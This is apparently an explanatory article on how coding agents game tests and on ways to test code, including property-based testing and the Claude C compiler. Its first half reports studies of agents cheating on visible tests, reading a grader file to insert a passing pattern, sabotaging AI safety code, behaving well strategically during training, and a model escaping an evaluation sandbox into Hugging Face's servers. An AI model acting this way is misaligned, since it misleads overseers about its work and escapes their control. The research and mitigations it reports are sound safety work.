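An agent's surroundings can change its behaviour as much as the choice of model does. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

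Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, looked for the same effect in an ordinary project. Mawer planted a test hack, marked as approved, in the code and ran Claude Code on the project 200 times. No run copied or removed the hack. Mawer attributes this to agents responding more to the rule for accepting work than to the code around them. That fits Vaid's first-round result, though the two experiments also differed in their tasks and models.

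### Does the habit spread beyond tests?

Training on faulty tests can teach a model to game them. Suppose a task's tests reject every honest solution, as some of the benchmark tests OpenAI audited did. If one of a model's eight attempts passes by special-casing the tests and the seven honest ones fail, the training update makes the model more likely to cheat and less likely to attempt the task honestly.

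*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) examines whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks also changes in other ways. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real Anthropic coding environments that they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and behaved well for strategic reasons when it believed it was in training. When it worked on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. Safety training on ordinary chat requests made its chat answers look normal, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

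The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model about the cheats and chose environments that allowed them, so an ordinary training run might produce less cheating and weaker side effects. InternetUA mentions another Anthropic study, from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

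One possible explanation is that the model learns to pursue high scores, whatever the task. The automatic process that assigns these scores is called the grader. Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves exactly like an honest one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what a model believed about its grader.

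Højmark and colleagues made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then worked on coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty they had made to a supervisor. If the copies behave differently, the cause must be what they learned from the documents. The researchers avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognise that as a test.

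They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run. The late version already broke its promise in close to 87% of cases before it saw any documents, so nearly all of its gap came from becoming honest after it read documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. It did so even though, according to those documents, OpenAI's leadership preferred it to finish the task.

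Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless preferences, such as whether code should use double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader over users or developers. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, the documents shifted the original model's behaviour towards the grader by an average of 33 percentage points. The shift was much larger, at 86 points, for a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

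The o3 results come from a single training run, and the released model had safety training that these versions lacked. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The documents probably did more than change beliefs about the grader, because both sets made the early version more honest. Højmark and colleagues suspect that simply reading so much about honesty had this effect.

### What reduces gaming?

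Hiding the tests from the agent worked best in ImpossibleBench and cut successful cheating to almost zero. But it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, presumably because the agents could no longer use the tests to find their own mistakes. Luu's *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* describes a milder version of this remedy. An agent spent a month speeding up a text-search program and fitted it closely to one public benchmark. When the agent learned that a second, hidden benchmark existed, it made its improvements more general, and performance on the hidden benchmark became acceptable. This is one anecdote without a comparison run, but it suggests that knowing about a hidden test can change what an agent writes.

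Hidden tests have to lack the patterns that let faulty code pass the visible ones. In the database case, more values with the same predictable pattern would not have exposed the fault, even if they were well hidden. The tests also have to be inaccessible to the agent. One of the o3 versions found a file named `grader.py` in its working environment, saw that it checked for a particular pattern, and added that pattern to code that didn't need it.

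If agents need to see the tests, developers can make the test files read-only. In ImpossibleBench, this restored performance on the solvable tasks and prevented agents from changing the files. Zhong and colleagues also put back the original tests before scoring. Read-only access worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. It can't stop agents from special-casing or altering comparisons, because neither requires changing the test files.

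Read-only files protect a test only if the system around them is secure. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation through an unknown flaw in the software that supplied its packages, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face described this in its analysis as an attempt to cheat the evaluation. Krentsel and colleagues argue that evaluators should verify isolation rather than assume it, for example by blocking all network traffic they haven't expressly allowed.

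Several checks are better than one if they fail on different programs. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of gamed programs. If their failures are unrelated, 4% get past both, but if they miss the same programs, 20% do. Adding more AI reviewers may therefore achieve little, because, as Krentsel and colleagues point out, reviewers who work from the same incomplete requirements miss the same problems. They recommend outside evidence, such as human judgment about the program's purpose, a comparison with another implementation, or a trial with a few real users. For the database, they propose a monitor that compares each value returned with the value originally written. Long practice in software engineering supports these proposals, but Krentsel and colleagues didn't measure how much gaming each one would catch.

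Clearer instructions can greatly reduce cheating on simple tasks. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the loosest prompt told the model to follow the description, pass all tests and leave them unmodified, and GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if the tests were faulty, and not to fit the code to them. GPT-5's rate fell to 1%, but o3 still cheated in 33% of cases. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

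Letting agents give up helped more. In the main experiments, agents that objected to a faulty test still had to use all their turns and kept receiving reports of failed tests. When Zhong and colleagues let them end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small drop in performance on solvable tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

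A prompt can also only name the cheats that its author has thought of. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) built known loopholes into command-line tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. One aim was to test whether general warnings also prevent cheats that they don't mention. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) draws on safety engineering to argue that preventing an action is more reliable than warning against it. If an agent must not use a system, the developer should remove the agent's access to it.

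All of these measures can limit gaming in a finished model, but repairing the tests before training would keep the algorithm from rewarding gaming. For the database, Krentsel and colleagues would add the missing requirement and use unpredictable values. The developers of MiMo-V2.6 and the Beam model have already removed or corrected defective tasks, though they did not isolate the effect on cheating. The best evidence that repairing tests would help comes from Anthropic's 2025 study, in which preventing the model from cheating during training also prevented the wider misbehaviour.

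To deal with cheats that developers fail to find, MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the misbehaviour elsewhere largely disappeared, perhaps because the model no longer associated cheating with breaking rules. Højmark and colleagues call the method a partial solution, citing later work in which it still had unwanted effects.

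Even flawless tests may not remove a model's tendency to seek the grader's approval. Once a task's tests are fixed, a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will get full marks, and so will a model that tries to do what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues conclude that simply adding more varied training tasks may also fail, because the reward doesn't let the training algorithm favour one model over the other.

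## Can a model write the tests that check its own code?

Developers often have a task but no tests for it, and a language model can write tests far faster than a person can. Choosing inputs is easy, since any list of integers will do for the function `largest`. Working out the expected outputs is harder, because the test writer can't rely on the program under test. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, planted bugs in Python libraries and asked models to expose them. In a sample of failed attempts with ordinary tests, 59% failed because of a wrong expected value.

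A model that misunderstands a task will probably repeat the misunderstanding in its tests. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bug that occurs only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this condition may fix the function for other lists, write a test with one of those lists, and conclude from the pass that it has resolved the issue. In a similar case, a task from Django, the agent's patch was supposed to reject an argument of the wrong type but skipped the check when the argument was an empty list. A test written separately, by a process that hadn't seen the patch, exposed the mistake.

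### Rewarding tests that separate right programs from wrong ones

A good test passes correct programs and fails plausible wrong ones. A developer who already has a reference solution can check both properties automatically, so test writing can have a verifiable reward of its own. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, trained models in this way. Let C* be the reference solution, C a wrong program, and (I, O) a generated test with input I and expected output O. The two stages use these rewards:

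R₁ = 1 if Exec(C*, I) = O, and 0 otherwise

R₂ = 1 if Exec(C*, I) = O and Exec(C, I) ≠ O, and 0 otherwise

Both rewards are also 0 if the model copies an example from the task description. If C is the version of `largest` that starts `best` at 0, three possible tests score as follows:

| Input | Expected output | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| [-5, -2] | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [-5, -2] | -2 | 1 | 1 |

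With R₁ alone, a model can earn the full reward by writing trivial tests. But R₂ is too hard to earn at first, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters got almost no reward from it for a long time. Xu and colleagues therefore used R₁ until about 75% of the generated tests were correct, then switched to R₂. The wrong programs came from the model's own recent attempts, so the tests had to target the mistakes it was making. The same network also learned to write programs, but its reward for those depended only on the tests in the dataset, so it couldn't raise that reward by writing easy tests.

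Tao and colleagues applied the same principle to issues in real repositories, using one copy of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write tests and another to repair the code. The test agent reads the issue and the old code but never sees a patch. If its test fails on the old code, as a test for an unfixed bug should, the system freezes the test so that the repair agent cannot change it. The repair agent then uses the test's output to revise its patch up to five times.

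In training, the system also runs each test on the reference fix and on up to eight other patches that the benchmark's official tests have already labelled right or wrong. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the correct patches that pass and the wrong patches that fail. If a test passes all of the correct patches and fails three out of four wrong ones, its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.875. The reward rises in steps:

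| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| no valid test | −0.2 |
| passes on the old code, or fails on the reference fix | 0 |
| fails on the old code and passes on the fix, balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| the same, balanced accuracy from 0.8 to below 1 | 0.5 |
| the same, balanced accuracy of 1 | 1.0 |

Before training, 22.2% of the test agent's attempts on SWE-bench Verified produced a test that failed on the old code and passed on the reference fix. Imitating a stronger model's work raised this to 39.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 62.2%. Training used only Python projects. The trained agent did about as well on Rust, at 66.7%, but scored 2.4% on Java.

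The repair agent did worse with poor tests than with no tests. Before training, it resolved 61.2% of the issues without generated tests, 57.3% with tests from its untrained test-writing counterpart, and 65.3% with tests from GPT-5.6 Sol. A test that encodes the wrong behaviour can lead the agent to abandon a correct patch. Training both agents raised the rate to 72.6%. Most of the gain over 61.2% came from better repairs, since the trained repair agent resolved 68.3% without tests. The tests added the other 4.3 points but required extra computation.

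A stronger model gained from writing its own tests without any special training. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 81.5% to 85.7% on the same benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro it gained only 0.7 points, although feedback from the official tests would have added 11.8. Tao and colleagues suggest that one generated test, focused on one behaviour, covers too few of the requirements in these larger tasks. (All of these rates depend on the benchmarks' own tests, including the faulty ones that OpenAI found.)

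Other developers reward test-writing models without using a stock of wrong programs. In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write tests that pass on a correct solution and cover as many of its branches as possible. At first the model mostly tested ordinary cases rather than boundary conditions, so they changed the formula to give a disproportionately large reward for covering the last few branches. In *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026), the reward depends mainly on how many planted faults the tests catch, as in mutation testing. The resulting model caught 49.9% of the faults with an average of 2.6 tests, while the best earlier method caught 31.3% with an average of 4.7.

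### Choosing among many programs

Generated tests can also filter a model's finished programs. The developer samples many programs for one task, asks the model for tests, runs every program on every test, and keeps the program that passes the most. Xu and colleagues sampled 16 programs for each problem in TACO, a collection of programming problems, and 32 for each problem in LiveCodeBench. They generated one test for each program.

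Before training, the gains from using a model's own tests to choose among its programs were uneven. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 5.6% of the TACO problems on the first attempt and 5.8% when its own tests chose the program. For the 7-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench, choosing by 32 generated tests raised the rate from 28.6% to 43.0%, while choosing by the two or three reliable example tests supplied with each problem raised it to 46.0%.

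Training the same model to write both code and tests helped more than training it for either job alone. These are the results for the smaller model on TACO:

| Training | Solved on the first attempt | Solved after selection by its own tests |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| code only | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| tests only | 7.9% | 15.4% |
| code and tests | 12.3% | 20.5% |

A model trained only on code wrote better programs but could barely identify the correct ones. Xu and colleagues selected among the jointly trained model's programs using tests from the model trained only on tests, and 18.8% of the selected programs were correct. The remaining gap to 20.5% suggests that a model writes better tests when it is trained on the mistakes of the coding model it will later check.

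An earlier method called CURE also trained a coder and a tester together. According to *RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026), the two learn from each other's feedback without a reference solution, and CURE's models outperformed others of similar size. Developers can use many more tasks when they don't need reference solutions. But if the coder and tester misread a task in the same way, they could reward each other for the mistake, unless some independent tests are used to check which programs are right.

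### When agreement picks the wrong answer

Xu and colleagues also worked out when selection by tests is reliable. Let α be the probability that a generated test has the wrong expected output. Let δ be the probability that a test is correct and also fails a given wrong program, taking the wrong program that is hardest to catch. If there are N programs, at least one of them correct, and K independent tests, and δ is greater than α, then:

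P(choosing a wrong program) ≤ (N − 1) · exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2)

For 32 programs and a gap of 0.5 between δ and α, the upper bound on the risk falls from 57% with 32 tests to about 3.5 in a million with 128. In practice, going from one test per program to four added less than two points to the larger model's results. The tests may have been less independent than the formula requires, and more tests don't help when all the sampled programs are wrong.

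More tests can make the choice of program worse if most samples share an error. Suppose a model writes ten versions of `largest`. Seven wrongly start `best` at 0, and three are correct. The model also writes a test for each version, using a different list of negative numbers each time, and works out the expected output by the same reasoning that produced the program. The expected output is then 0 in seven tests and the true largest element in three. Each faulty program passes seven tests and each correct one passes three, so the developer keeps a faulty program. In this example α is 0.7 and δ is 0.3, which violates the condition that δ exceed α. With 100 programs and 100 tests in the same proportions, each faulty program would pass 70 tests and each correct one would pass 30.

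A simpler method runs all the programs on the same inputs, groups those that return the same outputs, and keeps a program from the largest group. It doesn't need expected outputs, but it fails here too, because the seven faulty programs all return 0 for [-5, -2]. Agreement is useful when faulty programs return different wrong outputs. If each of the seven had returned a different wrong answer, the three correct programs would have formed the largest group.

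The analysis by Shi and colleagues gives a rough idea of how accurate the tests have to be. In their version, a program gets one vote for every generated suite that it passes completely. As the number of suites grows, their lower bound on the accuracy of the expected outputs approaches 1/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the average share of branches that the tests cover. The expected outputs must therefore be right at least 50% of the time if the tests cover every branch, and at least 67% if they cover half.

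### Does a model know when its code is right?

Selection only requires ranking the programs, but a developer deciding whether to use a single program wants to know how likely it is to be correct. A model can output a confidence with its code, and it is well calibrated if that confidence matches how often the code passes. For example, about 80% of the programs it gives 80% confidence should pass.

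Test results serve as the labels for measuring this. A researcher asks for a confidence for each of many programs, runs the tests, and sorts the programs into groups by stated confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and pass rate, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |pass rate_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of programs in group *b* and n is the total. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to 100 programs, of which 70 pass, and 60% to another 100, of which 50 pass. The gaps are 20 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 15 points and the model is overconfident. Confidence can have a low calibration error and still be useless for choosing between programs. For example, a model that assigns 60% to every program has no calibration error if 60% of them pass.

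Faults in the tests also carry over to the labels. METR found a gap of about 24 percentage points between test results and maintainers' decisions on SWE-bench Verified, so a model perfectly calibrated to those tests would overstate its chance of satisfying a maintainer by that amount.

Bruches and colleagues ran more than 22,000 test files in Java, Python and Go, then used the results to train a separate model that predicts, without running a new test, whether it will run successfully, whether it will cover new code, and whether it will catch more planted faults. The model's average F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, was 0.69 out of 1. Its predictions could save time when a project is slow to build, but they are too inaccurate to replace running the tests. F1 also covers only yes-or-no predictions, so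 it doesn't measure whether predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model's own tests to choose among its programs for TACO, and compared the results with those of a reward model, a network trained to score answers without running them. Before the two-stage training, 24.9% of the programs chosen by the reward model were correct, compared with 18.7% of those chosen using the tests. After the training, the figures were 31.1% for the reward model and 35.4% for the tests. Running the programs therefore worked better than scoring them only once the model had learned to write good tests.

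### Testing a rule instead of an answer

Property-based testing checks a general rule, called a property, on many generated inputs, so nobody has to work out an expected output for each one. The tester states the rule and describes what kinds of input to generate. With Hypothesis, the best-known tool for Python, a test of `largest` could look like this:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=1))
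def test_largest(xs):
    result = largest(xs)
    assert result in xs
    assert all(result >= x for x in xs)
```

The first line makes Hypothesis generate random lists of at least one integer, and the last two lines are the two clauses of the earlier specification of `largest`. When a list of negative numbers exposes the version that starts `best` at 0, Hypothesis shrinks the failing input (looks for a simpler one that still fails) and would probably report [-1]. This test would also have rejected the seven faulty programs in the earlier example, because 0 was not in any of the lists.

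Few programs have properties that define the right answer so completely. In a common kind of example, given by Anthropic, a program that converts data to the text format JSON and back should return the original data. That rule is easy to state but misses some errors. If the program reversed the order of the data in both directions, the two errors would cancel out and the test would pass.

Jing and colleagues measured how well models write tests that catch bugs, using 365 planted bugs in 40 Python libraries. The libraries' existing tests missed all of them, and random inputs of the most general kind rarely triggered them. The models had to find the relevant rules in the documentation. When told to use Hypothesis, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most bugs (83.4%) and Grok 4.1 Fast the fewest (42.1%). The newer Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%.

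When the prompt asked only for a test that fails on the current code, Opus 4.8 found 39.3% of the bugs. It usually stopped after exposing one bug, although most libraries had several. Telling it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation raised this to 80.8%, and also advising it on which kinds of property to look for added almost nothing. Some weaker models benefited from that advice, but Grok 4.1 Fast found fewer bugs with the full Hypothesis prompt than with the open-ended one.

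The mistakes in tests with fixed examples were mostly wrong expected values, while property tests mostly failed to generate the right inputs. In 31% of the sampled failures, the agent had told Hypothesis to discard the inputs that would have triggered the bug. In another 31%, it had chosen too narrow a range of values. Different models missed different bugs, and the eight original models together, under both prompts, reliably found 99.5% of the bugs.

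Outside a benchmark, nobody knows in advance which reported bugs are real. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent that infers properties from the code and documentation of Python packages and then tests them. They ran it on 100 popular packages and judged 56% of its bug reports valid on manual review. The rest were false alarms, so a person still had to check whether the agent had inferred the right property.

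### What happens when a developer names a technique?

Luu's *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* examines whether telling an agent how to test leads it to write better programs. It uses the Zstandard decoder task from the comparison of programming languages. The agents again ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but all of them wrote in Rust. There were 26 conditions, 25 with an added instruction and one without. The instructions named testing methods, libraries for property-based testing, and nine tools for proofs or mathematical models, including Lean 4 and TLA+. One instruction was "Make no mistakes". Luu also tried four "skills", which are files of advice that an agent can open. Each condition had 80 runs at medium effort and 80 at a very high setting.

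Agents with no added instruction did well above average, and no technique did far better than the rest. "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher than no instruction, but Luu could not distinguish its runs from ordinary variation. The exact ranking means little because, at a success rate of 63%, two conditions with 80 runs each would have to differ by about 15 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

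Luu then examined what the agents had done, and found that they rarely used a technique in the way that makes it valuable:

| Instruction | What happened in 160 runs |
|---|---|
| use QuickCheck, a property-based testing library | 63 runs checked only one property |
| use fuzzing | 10 runs generated structured inputs, and half of those found real bugs |
| compare independent implementations | 135 runs compared something, but none wrote two full versions |
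| use Kani, which checks Rust code against stated conditions | one run caught a non-trivial bug |
| audit the code afterwards | 152 runs did so, and 151 reported a problem and changed the code |

Most fuzzing runs sent random bytes, which the decoder rejected immediately, so the difficult code hardly ran. Agents told to compare implementations often wrote the same bug into both. Agents with proof tools mostly proved facts that had little to do with the likely bugs. One proof in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust code, assumed that three numbers were within a range and then concluded the same thing. Agents using another kind of solver analysed a formula that should have added a constant, but many still wrote code that used a bitwise "or" instead of addition.

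Agents told to use test-driven development, which means writing each test before the code it checks, did worse than agents given no instruction. Luu had predicted this with 55% confidence. The test-driven agents wrote twice as many tests, but those tests tended to avoid the hard cases. For example, one feature of the format splits data into four streams, and some agents tested it with four identical streams, which could not show whether the program had mixed them up. Agents also missed another common bug, reading bits in the wrong order, because their test data was the same forwards and backwards.

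A short skill that Luu wrote in a couple of minutes scored highest. It instructed agents to look for areas likely to contain subtle bugs and to choose inputs on which a correct program and a plausible wrong one would differ, which is close to what R₂ rewards. But the agents ignored its advice to check results from a fresh start, and in one run the agent identified bit order as risky but still tested it with symmetrical data. The three published skills did not help. One, from a collection with 250,000 stars on GitHub, scored almost as well as no instruction, but mainly because of runs in which the agent never opened it or read it late.

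The next model made the task nearly useless for comparing techniques. Luu reports in *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra* that Astra passed every hidden test in more than 99% of runs at medium effort, for about $1 each. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 63% of runs at medium effort, for $3.50 each, and 77% at very high effort, for $5.50 each. Astra also used the techniques more competently. For example, its fuzzing generated structured inputs that found non-trivial bugs. This could not affect the scores, because nearly every program was correct under every instruction.

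Luu therefore moved to harder tasks. On the email protocol IMAP, which had been too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol, agents without a testing instruction again did well, and some techniques did slightly better at a higher cost. On the Pandoc task from the language comparison, agents did not pass all the tests under any condition, even after about 14 rounds of work. Many techniques now beat no instruction, though test-driven development was again among the weaker ones. Agents given the property-based libraries finally wrote the kind of tests those libraries are meant for. These trials cost about $90,000, which paid for only 25 runs per condition, and Luu notes that the runs without an instruction may have done worse by chance.

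## Can an existing program serve as the answer key for a new one?

Working out expected outputs is the hard part of writing tests, but a developer can skip it if a trusted program already does the same job. Such a program is called a reference implementation. In differential testing, the developer runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. If `old_largest` is a trusted version of the function `largest`, the whole test takes three lines:

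```python
for _ in range(10_000):
    xs = random_list()
    assert largest(xs) == old_largest(xs)
```

Here `random_list` returns a random non-empty list of integers. `old_largest` computes the expected answer for every input it accepts, so nobody has to write down that the largest number in [-5, -2] is -2, and only computing time limits the number of tests. But a failure shows only that the two programs differ. If `old_largest` were the faulty version that starts `best` at 0, a correct new program would fail on [-5, -2] and one with the same mistake would pass.

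### A C compiler written by sixteen agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how AI agents at Anthropic wrote a C compiler. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for two weeks without internet access. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. Carlini worked mostly on the tests and feedback, reasoning that Claude would solve the wrong problem unless the check was nearly perfect.

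The agents first worked through existing test suites for C compilers. These contain many independent tests, so each agent could take a different failing one. The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites, including the "torture tests" of GCC, a compiler in development since 1987.

The Linux kernel was harder to divide up because its thousands of files have to work together. When a kernel doesn't start, it is hard to tell which file the compiler compiled incorrectly. All sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes.

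Carlini solved this with GCC. A script compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files that the new compiler had handled. If it didn't, the script switched some of those files to GCC and tried again. In a typical configuration with 2,844 C files, if the new compiler had mistranslated exactly one and each attempt halved the number of suspects, 12 attempts would be enough, since 2^12 is 4,096. Different random selections also led the agents to different bugs, so they could work in parallel again. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

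This differs slightly from the test of `largest`, because nobody compared the two compilers' output directly. GCC supplied parts that were known to be good, and the test was whether the kernel ran.

### What the tests left unchecked

The test suites checked whether compiled programs gave the right results, and the compiler was much weaker in other respects. Carlini reports that the programs it compiled ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations switched off. The demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into machine code and join the pieces into one program, because the new compiler's own versions were still buggy. The compiler also called GCC for part of the kernel's start-up code for ordinary PCs, which has to fit into 32 KB, because its own output for that part exceeded 60 KB. Carlini considered the compiler's Rust code reasonable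 but far below what an expert would write, and new features frequently broke old ones.

Outsiders soon measured some of these weaknesses. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) compares versions of the database SQLite built with each compiler:

| | GCC without optimization | Claude's compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Query results | correct | the same |
| Time to run the benchmark | 10.3 seconds | 2 hours 6 minutes |
| Size of the compiled program | 1.55 MB | 4.27 MB |
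| Memory used while compiling | 272 MB | 1,616 MB |

The benchmark took 737 times as long, but about 98% of that time went to a single query, which took 7,432 seconds compared with 0.047 seconds for the GCC version. Without that query, the slowdown would have been roughly tenfold. *CCC vs GCC* attributes the problem mainly to the compiled code moving values in and out of memory instead of keeping them in registers. In a small separate test, however, this made code only about four times slower. The article also estimates that the slow query takes a billion steps, which no processor core could complete in 0.047 seconds. The two versions of SQLite were therefore probably answering the query by different methods. The cause may be a mistranslation that affects speed but not results, which a comparison of query results could not detect.

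In the same evaluation, the new compiler accepted all 2,844 C files of the kernel without an error, but the build failed with 40,784 linking errors. The kernel in Carlini's demonstration did start, perhaps because the demonstration used GCC's assembler. Users also found that the example in the project's instructions, a program that prints a greeting, did not compile on fresh installations of two common Linux systems because the compiler couldn't find two standard files.

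Some differences between compiled programs don't show up when they run. *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* describes a program with a message inside a block that can never execute. GCC at its highest optimization setting removed the message, while Claude's compiler left it in the finished file, where anyone could read it. The two compiled versions behaved identically, but leftover text like this can reveal internal information.

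In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who created the compiler framework LLVM, called the compiler a competent textbook implementation. Lattner also saw design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests rather than handling C in general, and predicted that the compiler would not work well far beyond its test suites.

### Random programs as test inputs

Lattner's prediction is testable, because software can generate C programs that no test suite contains. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes the best-known generator, Csmith, from the University of Utah. Csmith writes random programs with loops, pointers and arithmetic. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from the final values of its variables. A script compiles each program with several compilers, runs each version and compares the checksums. If two differ,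 at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers a majority vote suggests which.

In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. GCC's developers classified 25 of the bugs as serious enough to block a release. One version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu compiled a comparison so that 1 counted as greater than 255. The existing test suites had missed these bugs, yet adding Csmith's programs to them barely increased the share of compiler code that the tests exercised. This is further evidence that coverage is a weak measure of a test suite.

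Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, which they attribute to the compilers' different internal designs. Programs written by one model, however, can share mistakes that mislead a vote among them. Agents in Luu's trials often repeated their own bugs in a second implementation, so a reference written by somebody else is likely to catch more bugs.

In its first outside tests, Claude's compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, a newer generator that can predict the right output itself. Regehr (2026), whose research group built both generators, then tried to repair the compiler. A tool shrank each failing program to a few lines, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex fixed the compiler, using GCC and LLVM as references. In many of the bugs, the compiler confused signed integers, which can be negative, with unsigned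 ones. After 11 fixes, it mistranslated none of about 200,000 programs from each generator, so its true failure rate on programs of that kind is probably below 1.5 in 100,000.

These results support only part of Lattner's criticism. The compiler did contain basic errors that its test suites had missed, and in a later post Regehr put the number at 34. But if its design had been built narrowly around those suites, small repairs probably would not have been enough. Regehr notes that the compiler could easily have been impossible to fix this way, and that the finding covers only the part of C that the two generators use.

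In that later post, *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (2026), Regehr argues that the agents would have avoided these bugs by using the generators during development. A similar check could have improved efficiency, for example by counting the instructions each compiled program executes and comparing the count with unoptimized GCC's. Regehr calls this second suggestion speculation, and knows of no good automatic check for whether a program is well organized or easy to maintain.

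Whether a test run finds failures also depends on which programs the generator can write. In 2011, Csmith's programs contained no text strings, fractional numbers or functions that call themselves. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that when Csmith had almost stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, other techniques still found many. The generator's biases kept it from reaching the parts of the compilers where bugs remained. *FunFuzz* (2026) cites evidence that Csmith now struggles to find new bugs in the latest versions of those compilers. The method was much more productive in compilers that had never been tested this way. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) notes that an adaptation of Csmith found more than 50 bugs, with no false alarms, in compilers for OpenCL, a language for programming graphics processors.

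### Programs with no defined meaning

Differential testing assumes that there is one right output, which isn't always true in C. The 1999 standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, for which it allows any result, and another 52 cases in which a compiler may choose among several options, such as the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments.

Adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined, for example. A compiler may therefore replace the expression `(x + 1) > x` with "true" without doing the addition, because the expression is true whenever the addition stays within range. Another compiler may do the addition, and on most processors the largest integer plus 1 wraps around to the most negative one, which makes the expression false. Both compilers are correct, so a differential test that included this case would report a bug that doesn't exist.

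The same freedom can cause serious problems for programmers who don't know about it. Yang and colleagues describe a security check in Google's Native Client, which was meant to confine untrusted code. After a routine edit, the check shifted a 32-bit number by 32 places, which is undefined, and the compiler turned the check into an instruction that did nothing. Undefined behaviour also prevents the C function in Trail of Bits' `n + 1` example from serving as the answer key when `n` is the largest integer.

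Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding these cases. It puts risky arithmetic inside functions that check the values first, tracks what each pointer can point to, and discards any code it cannot show to be safe. The problem can return when a tool shrinks a failing program, because removing a line may also remove the safeguard. In Regehr's work, a shortened program once contained undefined behaviour, and Codex went badly wrong trying to repair the compiler. Regehr noticed the cause and discarded the change.

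### A compiler with a proved core

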